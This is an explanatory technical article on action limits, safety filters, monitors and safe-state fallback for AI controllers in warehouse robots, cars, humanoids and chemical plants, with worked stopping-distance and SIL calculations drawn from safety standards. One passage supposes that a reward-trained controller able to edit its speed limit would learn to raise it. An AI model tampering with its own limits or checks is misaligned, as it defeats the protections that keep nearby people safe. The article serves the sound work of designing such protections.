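# Action limits and safe-state fallback for AI controllers in robots, vehicles and industrial plants

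## How AI controllers act on machines and what protects against their errors

Action limits and safe-state fallback are engineering measures for machines controlled by artificial intelligence (AI). An action limit restricts how large the controller's commands may be, how fast they may change, how long they may last, where the machine may go or which kinds of action it may take. A fallback transfers control from the AI to something simpler, which brings the machine to a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold with acceptably low risk and without the AI's help. Builders of robots, automated vehicles and industrial plants use versions of both measures because nobody can check every output of a large learned program in advance, and a wrong output in these machines has physical effects, such as turning a wheel or opening a valve.

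### The control loop

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) defines control, following a standard textbook, as causing a system variable to conform to a desired value. In a car's cruise control, the variable is speed, and the desired value, or setpoint, is the speed the driver has chosen.

In each pass of the control loop, sensors measure the plant (the robot, vehicle, chemical process or other physical thing being controlled) and its surroundings. Software combines the readings into an estimated state, which is a best guess at quantities such as position, speed, temperature and the locations of nearby objects. The controller uses this estimate to choose a command, and actuators such as motors, brakes and valves carry it out. The sensors then measure how the plant has changed, and the loop repeats. The time for one pass, called the cycle time, is often a few hundredths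 of a second on a mobile robot and much longer in a slow chemical process.

A toy model of cruise control that Ladkin reproduces shows how feedback reduces the speed error on a hill. The car's actual speed is *y* = 10(*u* − 0.5*w*), where *u* is the command to the engine and *w* is the steepness of the hill. For a desired speed *r*, a controller without feedback sets *u* = *r*/10, which gives *y* = *r* − 5*w*. If the desired speed is 60 and *w* = 1, the car travels at 55. A controller with feedback amplifies the difference between the desired and measured speeds by setting *u* = 100(*r* − *y*). Solving the two equations together gives *y* = (1000*r* − 5*w*)/1001, so the car travels at 59.9 on the same hill.

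Feedback also makes a controller harder to analyse. Each command changes the next sensor readings, so a small error can, after a few cycles, put the plant in a state that the designers never tested.

The running example is a warehouse robot that carries bins along aisles where people also walk. Its top speed is 2 m/s, and its brakes are guaranteed to slow it at 2 m/s². The total delay between a person stepping out and the brakes taking hold is 0.25 s, including sensing, computing and actuation. At top speed, the robot travels 0.5 m during the delay and another 1 m while braking. Once it is heading for someone at full speed, no decision by the controller can shorten this 1.5 m stopping distance.

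### What can sit in the controller's place

An AI controller is a learned or otherwise unverified program whose outputs move a machine or change a process. In a warehouse robot, it might be a reinforcement-learning policy, which is a function that maps the robot's estimated state to wheel speed. A training program tunes the policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximize a numerical reward. In a car, the controller might be a neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking.

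A neural network can adjust a conventional controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter on which, according to Ladkin, a neural network received the same sensor inputs as the conventional control algorithm and modified the algorithm's commands before they reached the actuators. One aim was to let the pilot fly with normal stick movements after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces.

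Newer controllers take instructions in words. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a sentence such as "put the red bin on the lower shelf" and produces robot motions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes such models, and language models more generally, as increasingly common in vehicles, drones and robots. In an industrial plant, a language-model agent can also read trends and operators' notes and change the setpoints of conventional controllers. It may act only every few minutes, but the controllers will still follow a bad setpoint.

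These programs work in very different ways, but each one outputs a command that an engineer can measure and limit, even when the reasons for it are unclear.

### Why testing rarely settles the matter

Technical report TR 5469, published in 2024 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives several reasons why tests of a learned model establish less than tests of ordinary software. India adopted the report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

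AI controllers trained on data are hard to verify, partly because they lack a specification. Training data replace written requirements, so a tester has no list of statements to check one at a time. Repairs are also hard to isolate. In ordinary safety software, engineers match each hazard to a countermeasure and verify that countermeasure separately, whereas training examples added to fix one hazard can disrupt what the model had learned about another. Test coverage is also less informative, because the structure of a neural network does not mirror the structure of the problem as well-written code does. After the machine enters service, operating conditions also drift away from those in the training data.

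Ladkin adds that the techniques in IEC 61508, the base standard for safety electronics, do not handle software whose inner workings are hard to analyze. Statistical evaluation could in theory assess such software, but specialists dispute its use where safety is involved.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the system as a whole. Information passes from sensors through perception and planning to physical action, and each transfer can lose or distort some of it. A high benchmark score for one model therefore does not show that the whole machine will stay within its limits or fail safely when conditions change.

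### Protection apart from control

In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had sensed her, but according to Ladkin its software kept changing and resetting its classification of her over the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking system in favour of its own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. Volvo's system might not have saved her, but with it disabled, the only automatic braking left was part of the Uber system that was driving the car.

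Engineers in hazardous industries keep control and protection separate. The control system runs the machine, and a protective system acts only when it detects one of a few dangerous conditions. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508 sets out the general method, and IEC 61511 applies it to process industries such as refining and chemicals. The basic unit in both is the safety function, which achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. In a heated reactor, for example, a sensor measures the temperature, a small dedicated computer compares it with a preset limit, and a valve cuts off the heating fluid if the temperature is too high.

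A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliable a safety function must be. A demand is an occasion when the function must act. If demands occur once a year or less, the SIL limits the probability that the function fails on demand. If they occur more often, or the function works continuously, the SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (demands once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
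|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The grade applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve or brake, and engineers determine the required grade by analyzing the hazards.

The right-hand column also shows how limited testing is. If a machine fails dangerously at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no dangerous failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the threshold of SIL 3, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less at λ = 10⁻⁷, which takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is about 3,400 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 3.4 years for a fleet of a thousand, and the hours already logged may no longer count as evidence once the controller is retrained. A temperature trip does not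 need this much testing because it is simple enough for engineers to read all of its logic and calculate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts.

The calculation for the combined system holds only if control and protection fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller makes one dangerous error a year and that the protective function fails on one demand in 500, which is SIL 2. One accident is then expected in 500 years. Now suppose that both depend on the same camera, and that a camera fault causes one in twenty of the controller's dangerous errors and disables the protective function at the same time. The accident rate rises to about one in 19 years, and a better protective computer would hardly change it. For this reason, the rule in the process industries is that the protective system has its own sensors, logic and valves. The equivalent on the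 warehouse robot is a laser scanner wired to the brakes by a path that bypasses the AI controller's computer.

### Where AI stands in relation to the safety function

TR 5469 covers three relations between AI and safety functions. AI can be part of the safety function, as when a neural network recognises a person and triggers the emergency stop. Conventional safety functions can keep AI-controlled equipment safe. Engineers can also use AI to help design a safety function that contains no AI. The second relation is the main subject from here on.

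ISO and IEC also grade AI from A to D by how close it comes to the safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. At level D, the AI is segregated and its behaviour controlled so that it cannot affect the safety function. Some AI, probably including many deep neural networks, does not fit the existing standards, and no supplementary method can show that it has the necessary properties. ISO and IEC knew of no adequate approach for such AI at levels A to C. At level D, the existing concepts of functional safety apply, and the AI may even continue learning in service.

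A machine's main controller will often struggle to qualify for level D. A robot policy that keeps heading for people, so that the emergency stop has to intervene, raises the demand rate, and TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as its example of level C. Limits on the controller's commands help because they catch many bad outputs before the last line of protection has to act.

For such limits, ISO and IEC describe a "supervision function with constraints", which some engineers call a safety cage. A conventional function computes a range of acceptable outputs from the current inputs and limits the AI's output to that range. If the range is too narrow, the system behaves like the limiter alone and the AI contributes nothing. A range based only on inputs also works poorly for machines with inertia, because what is safe depends on the machine's current state. For example, the warehouse robot can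 safely follow a command of 1 m/s in an empty aisle, but not with a person 40 cm ahead. For such machines, the supervisor has to compute a set of states within which conventional control can always keep the machine, and intervene at the edge of that set. These sets tend to be cautious, which costs the machine some performance.

A person can also act as supervisor, but this can add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who has not noticed black ice and takes over because the automated system seems to be driving too carefully.

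Ladkin doubts that the report's description of AI fits controllers at all. He reads it as describing a store of knowledge that an algorithm queries to make a prediction, whereas an adaptive controller sends commands to actuators and learns their effect only through the feedback loop. The wording he quotes differs from the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, which refers to a model and its parameters, and the passage on supervision covers control outputs directly. His objection therefore applies more to the report's general account of AI than to the safety cage. He also points out that a technical report contains guidance but no requirements, although courts may still treat it as a statement of good practice.

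Its successor, TS 22440, is to set requirements. It was proposed because existing cross-industry standards do not fully address AI in safety-critical systems, according to the original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*. The project now has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers the same three relations and is for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* ended on 11 April 2026. The specification was still a draft on 30 June 2026, when the consultancy Reynolds & Moore held its webinar *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard*. ISO published a separate document for road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial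 intelligence* (2024), in December 2024.

Practitioners remain wary of putting AI inside the safety function. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that if he had to defend such a use now, he would expect people to ask why he had taken the risk. He can imagine a day when he would have to explain why he had left AI out.

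### How the protective parts fit together

For the warehouse robot, engineers first define a safe operating envelope, the set of speeds, distances and places they judge acceptably safe. From it they derive action limits, such as a maximum speed for each aisle. A safety filter, software between the AI controller and the motors, changes any command that would take the robot outside the envelope. A monitor checks the robot and the controller for signs that the limits and filter are no longer enough, such as a failed sensor. When it finds one, it starts a fallback, in which a simpler, verified backup controller takes over and stops the robot. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, and Zheng and colleagues also recommend it. The scanner wired to the brakes stays independent of all these parts. The log records an intervention each time a limit, the filter, the monitor or a person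 overrides the AI controller, and engineers later use those records to decide whether to give the controller more or less freedom.

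## From hazards to numerical limits

Engineers set limits for a machine by working backwards from the accidents they want to prevent. The procedure has five steps, none of which requires knowing how the AI controller makes decisions.

1. List the hazards, meaning the ways in which the machine could injure people or do serious damage.
2. State each hazard as a condition that must never hold.
3. Translate the condition into variables that sensors can measure.
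4. Set a limit on those variables, with margins for sensor error and for the delay before a correction takes effect.
5. Decide how reliable the protection behind the limit must be.

For the first step, IEC 61511 requires process companies to record the causes, consequences and likelihood of each hazardous event, including events caused by human error (IEC, 2003). This rule comes from the first edition, which was replaced in 2016. The analysis has to cover start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets as well as normal running, but an AI controller's training data may come mostly from normal running. Engineers must also look for states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several vessels releasing gas into the same flare at once. An AI controller that adjusts many units could produce such a combination while keeping each unit within its own limit.

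### The warehouse robot

One hazard is that the warehouse robot could hit a person or a rack. The safety condition is that the robot must never be moving when it touches either. No sensor can measure a future collision, but the laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and wheel sensors measure the robot's speed. The robot can avoid a fixed obstacle as long as the distance to it is greater than the robot's stopping distance.

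At speed *v*, the robot travels *vt* during the total delay *t* before the brakes take hold, then *v*²/(2*b*) as it decelerates at rate *b*. Its stopping distance is the sum, *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*), which at top speed is the 1.5 m calculated earlier. A margin of 0.2 m, mainly for scanner error, raises the required distance to 1.7 m.

Solving the same equation for speed gives the limit for any free distance *d* and margin *m*:

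*v* = −*bt* + √(*b*²*t*² + 2*b*(*d* − *m*))

With 1.0 m of free space in front of a fixed obstacle, the speed cap is about 1.36 m/s. An engineer would probably round it down to 1.3 m/s.

People need more room because they may be walking toward the robot while it stops. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for workplaces that people share with robots, assumes an approach speed of 1.6 m/s where sensors cannot measure the person's speed, as Bricher and Müller explain in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025). The assumed speed rises to 2.0 m/s within 0.5 m of the robot. The warehouse robot takes 1 s to brake from top speed after a delay of 0.25 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 m in those 1.25 s, so the robot has to start reacting when the person is 3.7 m away.

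| Robot speed | Distance needed to a fixed obstacle | Distance needed to an approaching person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.39 m | 1.19 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.70 m | 1.90 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.14 m | 2.74 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.70 m | 3.70 m |

At a blind corner where the scanner can detect people only 2 m away, the robot should therefore travel at about 1 m/s.

These distances have to be calculated from worst-case braking and delay figures. If a wet floor halved the braking to 1 m/s², the robot would need 6.3 m instead of 3.7 m. At top speed, each extra 0.1 s of delay adds 0.36 m because the robot and the person both keep moving. Bricher and Müller measured the delay of a camera-based system by having the robot controller flash a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The longest delays occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, since most of the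 processing then had to run twice. They ran each measurement for 300 s, which estimates the maximum delay but cannot guarantee it. They add that a safety-rated system needs further margin for hardware faults and communication delays.

The calculation also assumes that people walk. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), a standard for positioning safeguards, gives speeds for walking and for moving an arm, but does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 3.75 m while the robot was stopping, which raises the required distance to 5.45 m. A site where people run, for example toward a fire exit, needs a lower robot speed or a barrier.

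### Separation, contact and the robot standards

The calculation for an approaching person follows the speed and separation monitoring method. In ISO/TS 15066, the required distance is *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r. The first three terms are the person's movement (2.0 m for the warehouse robot), the robot's movement during the delay (0.5 m) and its braking distance (1.0 m). *C* allows for how far a person might reach toward the robot, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*. *Z*d and *Z*r are the errors in locating the person and the robot. The robot's 0.2 m margin is tight because it has to cover *C*, *Z*d and *Z*r. A scanner mounted at shin height detects legs but not an outstretched arm, so a site where people lean or reach toward the robot would need a larger *C*.

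ISO/TS 15066 also allows contact if force and pressure stay below a limit for the body part involved. It distinguishes between contact in which the person can recoil and contact in which the robot clamps the person against something. Whether contact is safe also depends on the tool. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, robot-safety specialist Nelson Shea says that a force-limited robot still needs guarding if it holds a knife.

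Force limits alone would not suit the warehouse robot at full speed. If it weighs 300 kg when loaded, it has 600 J of kinetic energy at 2 m/s, about the energy of a 60 kg weight dropped from 1 m. At 0.2 m/s it has 6 J, though it could still crush a foot against a rack if the motors kept pushing. The two methods therefore work well together, with separation monitoring at high speed and force limits at low speed. Bricher and Müller tried this combination on a robot arm that tightened screws. When a person came too close, the arm slowed to a speed at which contact would stay within the limits, instead of stopping. This cut the time per task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. However, the system used neural networks to locate people and their body parts, which puts AI inside the safety function, and Bricher and Müller present it only as a feasibility study.

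Most of ISO/TS 15066 is now in Part 2 of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. According to Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can qualify as collaborative. Safe speed limits also depend on the application. A robot that is safe at 1.5 m/s in one aisle may be unsafe at that speed in another with a smoother floor or a blind corner. ISO 10218 also assumes that the people present are working adults and that the public stays out. A company that moved its robot from a warehouse to a shop would have to redo the analysis to account for children.

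The last step for the robot is to decide how reliable the scanner and brakes must be. Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, and people cross their paths every hour. If a scanner stops detecting people without raising an alarm, someone will soon be in that robot's way. A dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would produce one such failure in the fleet every two years, and 10⁻⁷ would produce one every 20 years. If the company can accept only the lower rate, the protective function needs SIL 3. This estimate assumes that the AI controller never steers around people, which is pessimistic, but relying on it to do so would make an unverified program part of the protection.

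### An industrial plant

Protective systems in industrial plants usually have to act much less often, so engineers work with the probability that a system fails when needed. The common method is layers of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety set out in a 2001 book, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails, and compare the result with a target.

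Suppose that an AI controller adjusts the feed and heating of a pressure vessel, and that the company will accept a burst once in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high but fails 1 time in 100. The other layer is a trip, a protective function that shuts the process down. Its allowed probability of failure is the target divided by the other two figures:

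allowed failure probability = target ÷ (dangerous demands per year × relief valve failure probability)

If the AI controller causes a dangerous demand once in ten years, the trip can fail on at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.01 of demands, or 1 in 100. If it causes one every year, the limit is 1 in 1,000. These values lie on the boundaries between SIL 1 and 2 and between SIL 2 and 3, so a cautious designer would choose SIL 2 in the first case and SIL 3 in the second. SIL 3 costs more, since the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 generally requires sensors and valves to tolerate two faults at SIL 3 but only one at SIL 2.

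The choice between once a year and once in ten years therefore matters a great deal. IEC does not let engineers assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system. That is about one in 11 years, which analysts usually round to one in ten. An AI controller may well do worse. To show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one dangerous demand in ten years, a company would need about 30 years of operation without one. Showing fewer than one a year takes about three years, so once a year is much easier to defend for a new AI controller.

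A safety assessment can also give an AI controller only a little credit as a layer of protection, even if it can, for example, detect rising pressure and reduce the feed. IEC requires the risk reduction claimed for an ordinary control system to be less than a factor of ten, and notes that the same system may have caused the problem. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, counts operators' actions as part of that control system, so the same limit should probably apply to an AI agent that takes over an operator's work.

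Other causes of overpressure add to the demands that the AI controller places on the trip. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) compares analyzing such causes one at a time with analyzing them together. Suppose operators cause a dangerous demand once in ten years, as often as the AI controller does. Analyzed separately, each cause allows the trip to fail 1 time in 100. With that trip, however, the two causes together would produce bursts at twice the target rate, so the trip may fail only 1 time in 200.

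The precision of these results can mislead. In *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, Beedle (2020) gives the example of a vessel that can overfill because a control loop fails or an operator makes a mistake during start-up. If the target is one death in a million years, the trip can be allowed to fail at most 0.83% of the times it is needed, which only just requires SIL 2. If the target is one death in 100,000 years, SIL 1 would be enough. Beedle warns that companies often choose the stricter target by mistake because they apply a published figure for a worker's total risk to a single type of accident.

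Beedle also thinks that one dangerous failure per control loop in ten years is usually pessimistic. A complex with 200 loops would then have a dangerous failure every few weeks, which does not seem to match experience. Many failures are also slow drifts that operators have time to notice. Neither argument applies well to an AI controller, which can move several setpoints at once and by a large step. Beedle would treat two loops in one control system as reasonably independent if they use separate input and output cards, but they are no longer independent if an AI controller writes both setpoints.

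IEC also requires companies to compare the actual rate of demands with the rate they assumed. If a company assumed one demand every ten years, the probability of two in the first year would be about 1 in 200, so two demands that soon would be a good reason to redo the calculation with a higher rate.

### Process safety time

A reliable trip is useless if it acts too late. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* follows IEC 61508 in defining process safety time as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does nothing. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, the current edition of IEC 61511 requires each protective function to bring the process to a safe state within this time.

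In an invented example, a reactor normally runs at 150 °C and becomes uncontrollable at 180 °C. If the AI controller opens the heating valve fully, the temperature rises by 0.1 °C per second, so the process safety time is 300 s. A trip set at 170 °C has only the last 100 s to work. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures the available time from the trip point for this reason, and because engineers often cannot tell when the original failure began. A common rule allows the trip half of the process safety time, which is 50 s when measured from the trip point. If the rule were applied to the full 300 s, it would permit a response of 150 s, and the reactor would reach 185 °C before the heating stopped.

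Dearden considers the 50% rule somewhat arbitrary. The margin allows for trips slowing with age as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. The rule covers a trip that slows by 7% a year, which takes about twice as long after ten years. For clean equipment, Dearden suggests allowing 2% a year, or about 22% over ten years.

Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor can read 2 °C too low. The real temperature may then be 172 °C when the trip starts, which leaves 80 s for the trip to finish. A trip that takes 40 s when new would take the full 80 s after ten years in a dirty process, but only 49 s in a clean one. This assumes that the temperature stops rising as soon as the heating valve closes. If hot fluid in the jacket keeps warming the reactor, engineers have to set the trip at a lower temperature.

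The AI controller's own temperature limit should be lower still, perhaps 160 °C, so that ordinary corrections do not set off the trip. The calculation should use the fastest heating rate that the valve and heater can physically produce, rather than the rate the AI controller normally uses, because the trip exists for when the controller behaves abnormally.

### Vehicles and hazards without a fault

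A car meets more kinds of situations than a warehouse robot, so its manufacturer also limits where and when the automated system may drive. A UN working paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, defines the operational design domain as the set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated driving feature. These conditions can include road types, weather, speeds and times of day.

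Each condition has to be turned into something the car can measure before it can serve as a limit. "No thick fog" can become a minimum distance at which the sensors detect a stationary object. Suppose a car has a delay of 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 5 m. If it can detect the object at 60 m, the stopping-distance equation gives a maximum speed of about 82 km/h. If fog cuts detection to 30 m, the limit falls to about 52 km/h, and if a wet road also reduces braking to 4 m/s², it falls to about 44 km/h. On a motorway, where 44 km/h would itself be dangerous, the manufacturer might exclude such fog from the domain.

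A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain and demonstrate safety for the intended scope, according to the law firm summary Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN rules on driver assistance, published in EU law by EUR-Lex, require an automated driving system to handle every situation that one can reasonably expect within its domain, without help from the driver. Each road type or weather condition added to the domain therefore gives the manufacturer more to prove, so keeping the domain narrow is often the safety measure that takes the least work.

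Some hazards arise even when every component works as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers hazards caused by an incomplete specification or by the limits of what a system can do, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO calls the circumstance that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using an assistance system. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers component faults.

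The Uber crash in Tempe shows how serious such a weakness can be. The sensors detected a woman, but the software kept reclassifying her. In a simpler case, the warehouse robot's shin-height scanner will miss pipes that stick out of a shelf at chest height, even if the scanner never fails. Engineers calculate the scanner's SIL from failure rates, so it does not account for this hazard. The hazard list should therefore include triggering conditions as well as broken parts.

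ISO 21448 lists functional restrictions as a remedy. For the dazzled camera, a manufacturer could lower the speed limit when the sun is low and ahead, or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. These restrictions work only for triggering conditions that someone has identified. Under the standard, manufacturers therefore evaluate unknown scenarios separately from known ones. A general speed limit still helps in an unforeseen situation, because a slower vehicle has more time to stop and does less damage in a collision.

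### Who owns the limits

Several organizations supply the figures used to set a limit. The robot's maker guarantees the braking, the company that installs the robot measures the delay, and the warehouse operator decides who may walk in which aisle. One named person, normally the safety engineer for the installation, should be responsible for the resulting limit. Someone outside the team that trains the AI controller should approve any change. IEC similarly requires process companies to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team when they assess a protective system.

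The AI controller must not be able to edit the limits. Training by trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward. A robot rewarded for delivering bins quickly will score better with a higher speed limit, so if it can change that limit during training, it is likely to learn to do so. Even without that incentive, a software fault or an intruder in the controller's computer could both issue a dangerous command and remove the limit that should have stopped it. The earlier calculations would then be invalid, because they treat the controller and the protection as independent.

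IEC requires designers to prevent changes to safety software from the operators' screens. Engineers make changes through a separate interface, with security measures and documentation. Smart sensors also need write protection, because rescaling a sensor changes the physical value at which the trip activates, even if the trip setting stays the same. On the warehouse robot, the same protection should cover the scanner's detection zones, the stored braking figure and the map of aisles where people walk.

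The AI controller can still choose among limits engineers have approved. In batch production, IEC allows a protective system to use different trip points for different recipes, provided that wrong information from the control system cannot compromise safety. The warehouse robot's controller could request a higher speed limit in an aisle closed to people, but the safety computer would apply it only while switches showed that the aisle's gates were shut.

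## Choosing the safe state

The speed limits for the warehouse robot are based on the assumption that stopping makes it safe. This is usually true for a wheeled robot on a flat floor. But a two-legged robot may fall over when it stops, and a car that stops on a railway line is in more danger than one that keeps going. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state for each machine before they design the backup controller.

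A good safe state passes four tests:

1. The machine can reach it from every condition that the limits permit.
2. The machine can stay in it until someone has dealt with the fault.
3. Reaching it and staying in it need nothing that may already have failed.
4. It does not endanger anyone else.

The obvious candidate for the warehouse robot's safe state is a standstill with the wheel brakes on. The robot can reach this state from top speed if it always has 1.5 m of clear floor ahead, plus margins for scanner error and for people walking toward it. The limits and the safe state therefore depend on each other. If the warehouse raised the top speed to 3 m/s, the stopping distance would double to 3 m, and engineers would have to recalculate every limit based on that distance.

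Staying stopped is harder on a slope. On a 5% ramp, gravity pulls a 300 kg robot downhill with a force of about 150 N. If the motors hold it in place, it will start to roll when the battery runs out. A spring-applied brake avoids this, because electric power holds the brake open and a spring closes it when the power fails. It also passes the third test, since it works without the battery, the network or any computer.

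A robot standing in the doorway of a fire exit passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. An action limit will help where a better brake won't. The robot may enter the doorway only when the floor beyond it is clear, so that it never has to wait there. If each crossing takes 2 s and the robot makes 100 crossings in a 16-hour day, about one randomly timed fault in 290 will still strand it in the doorway. For those cases it needs a brake-release lever, so that people can push it aside.

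### Cutting the power or carrying on

A fail-safe machine goes to its safe state when it loses power or a signal, as a spring brake does. A fail-operational machine keeps a function running after a fault, usually in a reduced form, because losing that function would be dangerous. A car at motorway speed, for instance, has to keep steering.

Fail-operational designs cost more because they need a second motor, computer or power supply. The longer this backup has to run, the more reliable it must be. For example, if a backup steering unit fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and must work for 10 s while the car stops, the chance that it fails in that time is about 3 in 100 million.

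A much greater risk is that the spare failed earlier and nobody noticed. If a workshop tests the spare once every 5,000 operating hours, it will be broken 2.5% of the time on average. Testing it at the start of every 16-hour day cuts this to 0.008%. For a short fallback, frequent testing therefore reduces the risk far more than a more durable spare would.

### Stopping a robot

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarizes them for users of its robot arms:

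- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the robot to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Category 0 needs the fewest working parts, so it suits faults in the drives. However, a machine without brakes coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people out of its reach while it does. If the warehouse robot had no spring brakes and slowed only through rolling resistance, at perhaps 0.2 m/s², it would take 10 m to stop from top speed.

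A category 1 stop is often the better choice when the drives still work, because the motors can slow the machine smoothly and keep a load from sliding off. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes an ABB robot controller that uses the motors to stop the arm and removes their power after about 1 second. This is the default for the input that stops the robot during automatic operation.

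A category 1 stop is weakest before power is cut. Schneider Electric does not treat the controlled deceleration in its version as safety-relevant, so a designer has to allow for drives that fail to decelerate on command. Suppose the warehouse robot's safety computer cuts power 1.2 s after ordering a stop, and a faulty drive keeps the robot at 2 m/s until then. The robot travels 0.5 m during the initial delay, 2.4 m before power is cut and 1 m under the spring brakes, for a total of 3.9 m instead of 1.5 m. If the safety computer checks the speed and cuts power after 0.1 s without deceleration, the total falls to 1.7 m.

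A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so the machine can restart quickly, but the motors could still move it. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 for shutdowns in dangerous situations and reserves it for changes of operating mode. Universal Robots lists category 2 among the stops its arms can initiate and relates it to the safe-stop functions in IEC 61800-5-2, a standard for electric drives. One of these functions, SS2, monitors whether the machine stays still while the power is on. Without such monitoring, only ordinary control software protects a person standing next to a paused robot.

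The safe state for a robot arm holding a load has to secure the load as well as stop the arm. Brakes in the joints can hold the arm up after a power cut, but a vacuum gripper without a vacuum reserve will drop the load. A 10 kg part that falls from 1.5 m lands at 5.4 m/s. A spring-closed gripper, or a vacuum tank with a non-return valve, prevents the drop. If the arm has pinned someone against a table, the locked brakes will keep the person there, so the safe state also has to include a way to release the brakes by hand.

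### Robots that have to balance

A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. After a category 0 stop it falls, whether its joints go slack or lock.

A locked humanoid falls roughly like a rigid pole with its weight 0.9 m above the floor. A small initial lean *θ*₀ grows as *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.30 s, so a lean of 2° becomes 20° in 0.9 s. If the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 J, compared with the 600 J of kinetic energy that the loaded warehouse robot has at top speed.

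The natural alternative is a category 1 stop in which the robot sits or kneels before the power is cut. Whether this passes the third test depends on the fault. If the AI controller crashes or the cameras fail, the leg motors, joint sensors, balance sensor and battery should still work, and a simple program can lower the robot. If a hip motor has failed, the same program may make the robot fall. A designer can duplicate some of these parts to make balancing fail-operational for the few seconds that sitting takes, but duplicating every leg motor would add a lot of weight.

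Keeping people at a distance can protect them from the remaining faults. Suppose nobody may come within 1.7 m of the robot, a distance equal to its height, until it has sat down. If the robot takes 0.25 s to react and 2 s to sit, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.6 m in that time, so the robot has to start sitting when the person is 5.3 m away. The warehouse robot at top speed needs 3.7 m. A humanoid that is standing still can need more room than a much heavier wheeled robot in motion. This makes the humanoid hard to use among people unless its balancing is reliable enough to count as protection.

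ISO began a separate project, ISO 25785-1, on safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, on legs or wheels, and was still drafting the standard in 2025. The main difficulty for any such standard is that cutting the power cannot be the last resort, because the robot would fall. A four-legged robot is an easier case, since its body is closer to the floor and it can stand with little effort while it prepares to lie down.

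### Industrial plants

Process engineers can cheaply build a safe state into a valve by using a spring. Air pressure or electricity holds the valve in its working position, and when the supply fails, the spring shuts a fail-closed valve or opens a fail-open one.

In the heated reactor from the earlier example, the heating and feed valves should fail closed, and the cooling valve should fail open. No spring can keep the stirrer running if the power fails. If it stops, the ingredients may settle into layers and then react violently when someone restarts it. The stirrer therefore needs a backup power supply, although the equipment around it can be fail-safe. The result is a partial safe state in which feed and heating are off, and cooling and stirring continue.

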